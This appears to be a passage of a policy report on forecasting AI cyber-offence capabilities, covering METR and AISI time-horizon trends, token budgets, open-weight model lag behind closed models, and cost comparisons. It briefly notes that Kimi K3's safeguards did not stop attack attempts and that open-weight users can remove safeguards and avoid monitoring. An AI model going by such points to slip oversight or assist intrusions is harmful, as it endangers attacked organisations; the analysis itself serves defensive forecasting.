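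Errors in the human timings affect doubling times less than they affect horizons. Overestimating every human time by the same factor lengthens all the horizons but does not change the ratio between two models' horizons, so the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's software data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would shift the date when models reach a given horizon by more than four months.

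An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time too. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent progress would have been faster than the trend suggests. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

The choice of tasks also affects the forecast. When METR (2026) revised its software tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models were the same. Two versions of GPT-4 did worse on the new tasks and GPT-5 did better, which made the trend line steeper. The change raises the implied growth over a year from roughly tenfold to seventeenfold.

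### Why progress looks faster with more tokens

In its later work on computing budgets, AISI found that the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of extra tokens and so their results improve more than those of older models.

Take an invented older model and a newer one released a year later, whose horizons match AISI's estimates for the mid-2026 frontier:

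| Budget per task | Older model | Newer model | Doublings in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 3.0 | 4 months |
| 50 million tokens | 30 minutes | 14 hours | 4.8 | 2.5 months |

The larger budget doubles the older model's horizon but multiplies the newer one's by seven. This widens the gap between the two models from 3 doublings to 4.8, making the trend 60% steeper.

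The 60% steepening from a larger token budget applies only to the year before AISI's mid-2026 analysis, while AISI's 4.7-month doubling time covers progress from late 2024 to February 2026. Earlier models gained less from extra tokens, so the larger budget probably steepened the trend by less than 60% over that longer period. Dividing 4.7 months by 1.6 therefore probably gives too short a doubling time, 2.9 months. The 60% correction applies to the doubling time at 2.5 million tokens for the year before the analysis, which may have been shorter than 4.7 months because that year included Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

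The 60% figure also depends heavily on the newest models' horizons, which are hard to measure. In the example, if the newer model's horizon at the larger budget were 10 hours instead of 14, the trend would be 44% steeper. If it were 28 hours, the trend would be 94% steeper. AISI's tasks are too short to rule out a 28-hour horizon.

### Cheaper runs and unfinished models

Testing every new model with 50 or 100 million tokens per task is expensive, so AISI is developing ways to forecast the results from smaller runs. This should work best where success rises smoothly with the token budget, as it does on average across AISI's short tasks. It works badly when a task can't be completed below some minimum number of tokens. No model that AISI had tested by mid-2026 could complete The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so runs of up to 10 million would have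 given a forecaster no completed attacks to project from.

Such a projection applies to the same model given more tokens, not to its successor. Newer models often complete the same tasks at lower cost. GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, typically solved the Zero Energy range for about 40% of what it had cost GPT-6 Astra. An expensive success is therefore a good sign that a newer model will soon succeed at lower cost. A failure is much less informative. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but the next OpenAI model AISI tested succeeded in every completed run.

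Developers can get more direct evidence by testing a model before it is finished, but the model may improve after the test. The later version of Mythos Preview that AISI received solved The Last Ones twice as often as the earlier one and completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had not. With ten attempts each, either improvement could be luck, but AISI found that the later version had stronger cyber results overall. A developer that clears an early version needs to repeat the tests on the final one.

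Tests run before a model's release also give little advance warning of what it can do, particularly to outsiders. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra four days before OpenAI released the model, and published the results two weeks after.

### The record so far

Evaluators have repeatedly expected their tests to last longer than they did. Cybench's creators hoped it would stay relevant for years, but the best models saturated it in about twenty months. Constantin reported that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The two Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it.

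Individual forecasts have a more mixed record. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. The record at the time was about five hours. By March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

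Cotra's original estimates look better now. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, close to her original median. The comparison is rough because METR had added new, harder tasks. Taken at face value, METR's February and November figures also imply a doubling time of nearly eight months, about half the speed of METR's own trend. But the February figure of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was a poor basis for any trend, and perhaps for Cotra's change of mind.

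People are also more likely to write about a forecast that went wrong than one that came roughly true, which makes the field look worse at forecasting than it is. Progress has sometimes been slower than expected. On short tasks that test evasion, Irregular found almost no improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, though Astra did far better in other areas.

Government forecasts are usually about attacks rather than test scores. In 2025 the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly keep making parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, and so increase the frequency and intensity of attacks. On its published scale, "almost certain" means a probability of at least 95%. The NCSC's reports from autumn 2026 are consistent with that judgement.

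NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* extends the agency's outlook to 2028. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports the agency's view that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. Attackers were already using AI on old weaknesses in 2026, so whether this forecast comes true depends mostly on what counts as "at scale". A forecast of the number of incidents would be easier to check.

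### How soon open-weight models catch up

If open-weight models reach the level of the best closed models after a steady delay, today's closed models can be used to forecast what anyone will be able to download later. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the delay was 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025.

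| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

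Open models were further behind on the long attack than on the short tasks. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few cyber ranges, but long attacks are closer to what an intruder has to do.

If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, they will match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027 and GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June. Even a ten-month delay would put both dates in 2027, when the NCSC expects openly available models to reach a similar level. But AISI measured the delay against models released before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the larger jumps those two made.

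The delay between frontier and open models can shrink without open models catching up in ability. If the best horizon doubles every eight months, a model with half that horizon is eight months behind. If the doubling time then falls to four months, a model with half the best horizon is only four months behind. Faster progress at the frontier may therefore explain some of the drop in the delay since 2025.

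The open models were also cheaper to run. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Open-weight model | Cost per task | Closed model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

At these prices, 1,000 such tasks would cost $280 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $12,500 with Opus 4.5. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. Low prices matter most to someone who wants to try the same fairly easy attack on many targets. They help much less with The Last Ones, where DeepSeek's model got stuck even with 100 million tokens.

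AISI describes the delay as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have equally capable ones without safeguards. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that this time helps defenders less than it seems to, because a capability soon spreads beyond the model that first showed it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and 23 days later, on 30 April 2026, AISI published results showing that GPT-5.5 performed comparably on expert-level cyber tasks. The paper also points out that anyone can use published scaffolds, and that state-backed groups and organised criminals can already obtain good ones.

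This is a strong argument against relying on restrictions on one model. It is a weaker objection to AISI's measure of preparation time, because OpenAI could still monitor GPT-5.5's users and block them. With an open-weight model, users can remove the safeguards and run it without being monitored. A better scaffold could shorten the delay, though, and AISI says its set-up probably understated the open models' capabilities slightly.

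### Kimi K3 as a check

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was an early test of the measured delay. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and later released its weights, as TechInformed confirms. AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it clearly better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models.

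On the cyber range The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the range in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

Kimi K3's average fits the delay that AISI measured. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, averaged 16 steps with the same token limit, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind it on this test.

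The lag in exploit development is harder to date. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but Kimi K3 achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20. This large gap in ability may not mean a long delay, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both current in the spring, also failed to achieve full code execution on any of the flaws in the benchmark's standard set-up. With a delay of 4 to 7 months, an open model would match Mythos Preview's April results between August and November, so Kimi K3 came too early to test that prediction. Running the same joint test on the best open model available in November would test it better.

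The Decoder reported that CAISI has also combined its cyber results since early 2025 into one scale, and that both American and Chinese models are improving on it. Kimi K3's position on the scale is less certain than the other models' because it is based only on ExploitBench.

### What could bend the trend

Progress may slow where models get little feedback. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can use them for training. METR's November update included tasks that need more judgement, such as designing new tests of AI. Its staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

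In hacking, an agent gets immediate feedback on whether an exploit has worked, but it may never get any when it sets off a silent alarm. This could explain why Astra improved a lot at exploiting flaws but little at evasion, although Irregular's short tasks are too few to establish the cause.

Computing power could limit progress too. AISI expects that tasks that take a person a week will require billions of tokens. At the price per token of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, a billion tokens would cost about $2,300. An intruder might pay several times that for one valuable target, but not for each of a thousand small companies. Computing power will be less of a limit if tokens get cheaper or models need fewer of them.

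Developing new models also takes computing power. Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that AI's contribution to AI research has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running into a shortage of computing power, but thinks a shortage could still come later. Until it does, AI's contribution could make the trend steeper instead of flatter.

Active defences could keep attacks from succeeding even if models continue to improve. AISI fits its trend to tasks without active defences, which it plans to add to its ranges. If defenders stopped half of all attacks before they finished, an agent that would complete 40% of its attacks on an undefended network would succeed in only 20%. In that case, even a successor that never made a mistake couldn't exceed 50% unless it also got better at avoiding detection.

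Patches have a similar effect. A benchmark keeps its old software, so each new model faces the same flaws, but developers use the same models to find and fix flaws in their products. If they fix the easy ones first, the next model has to find harder ones, and attacks on up-to-date products could become rarer even as models improve. Old systems that no longer receive updates will still have the same flaws when attackers use next year's model.
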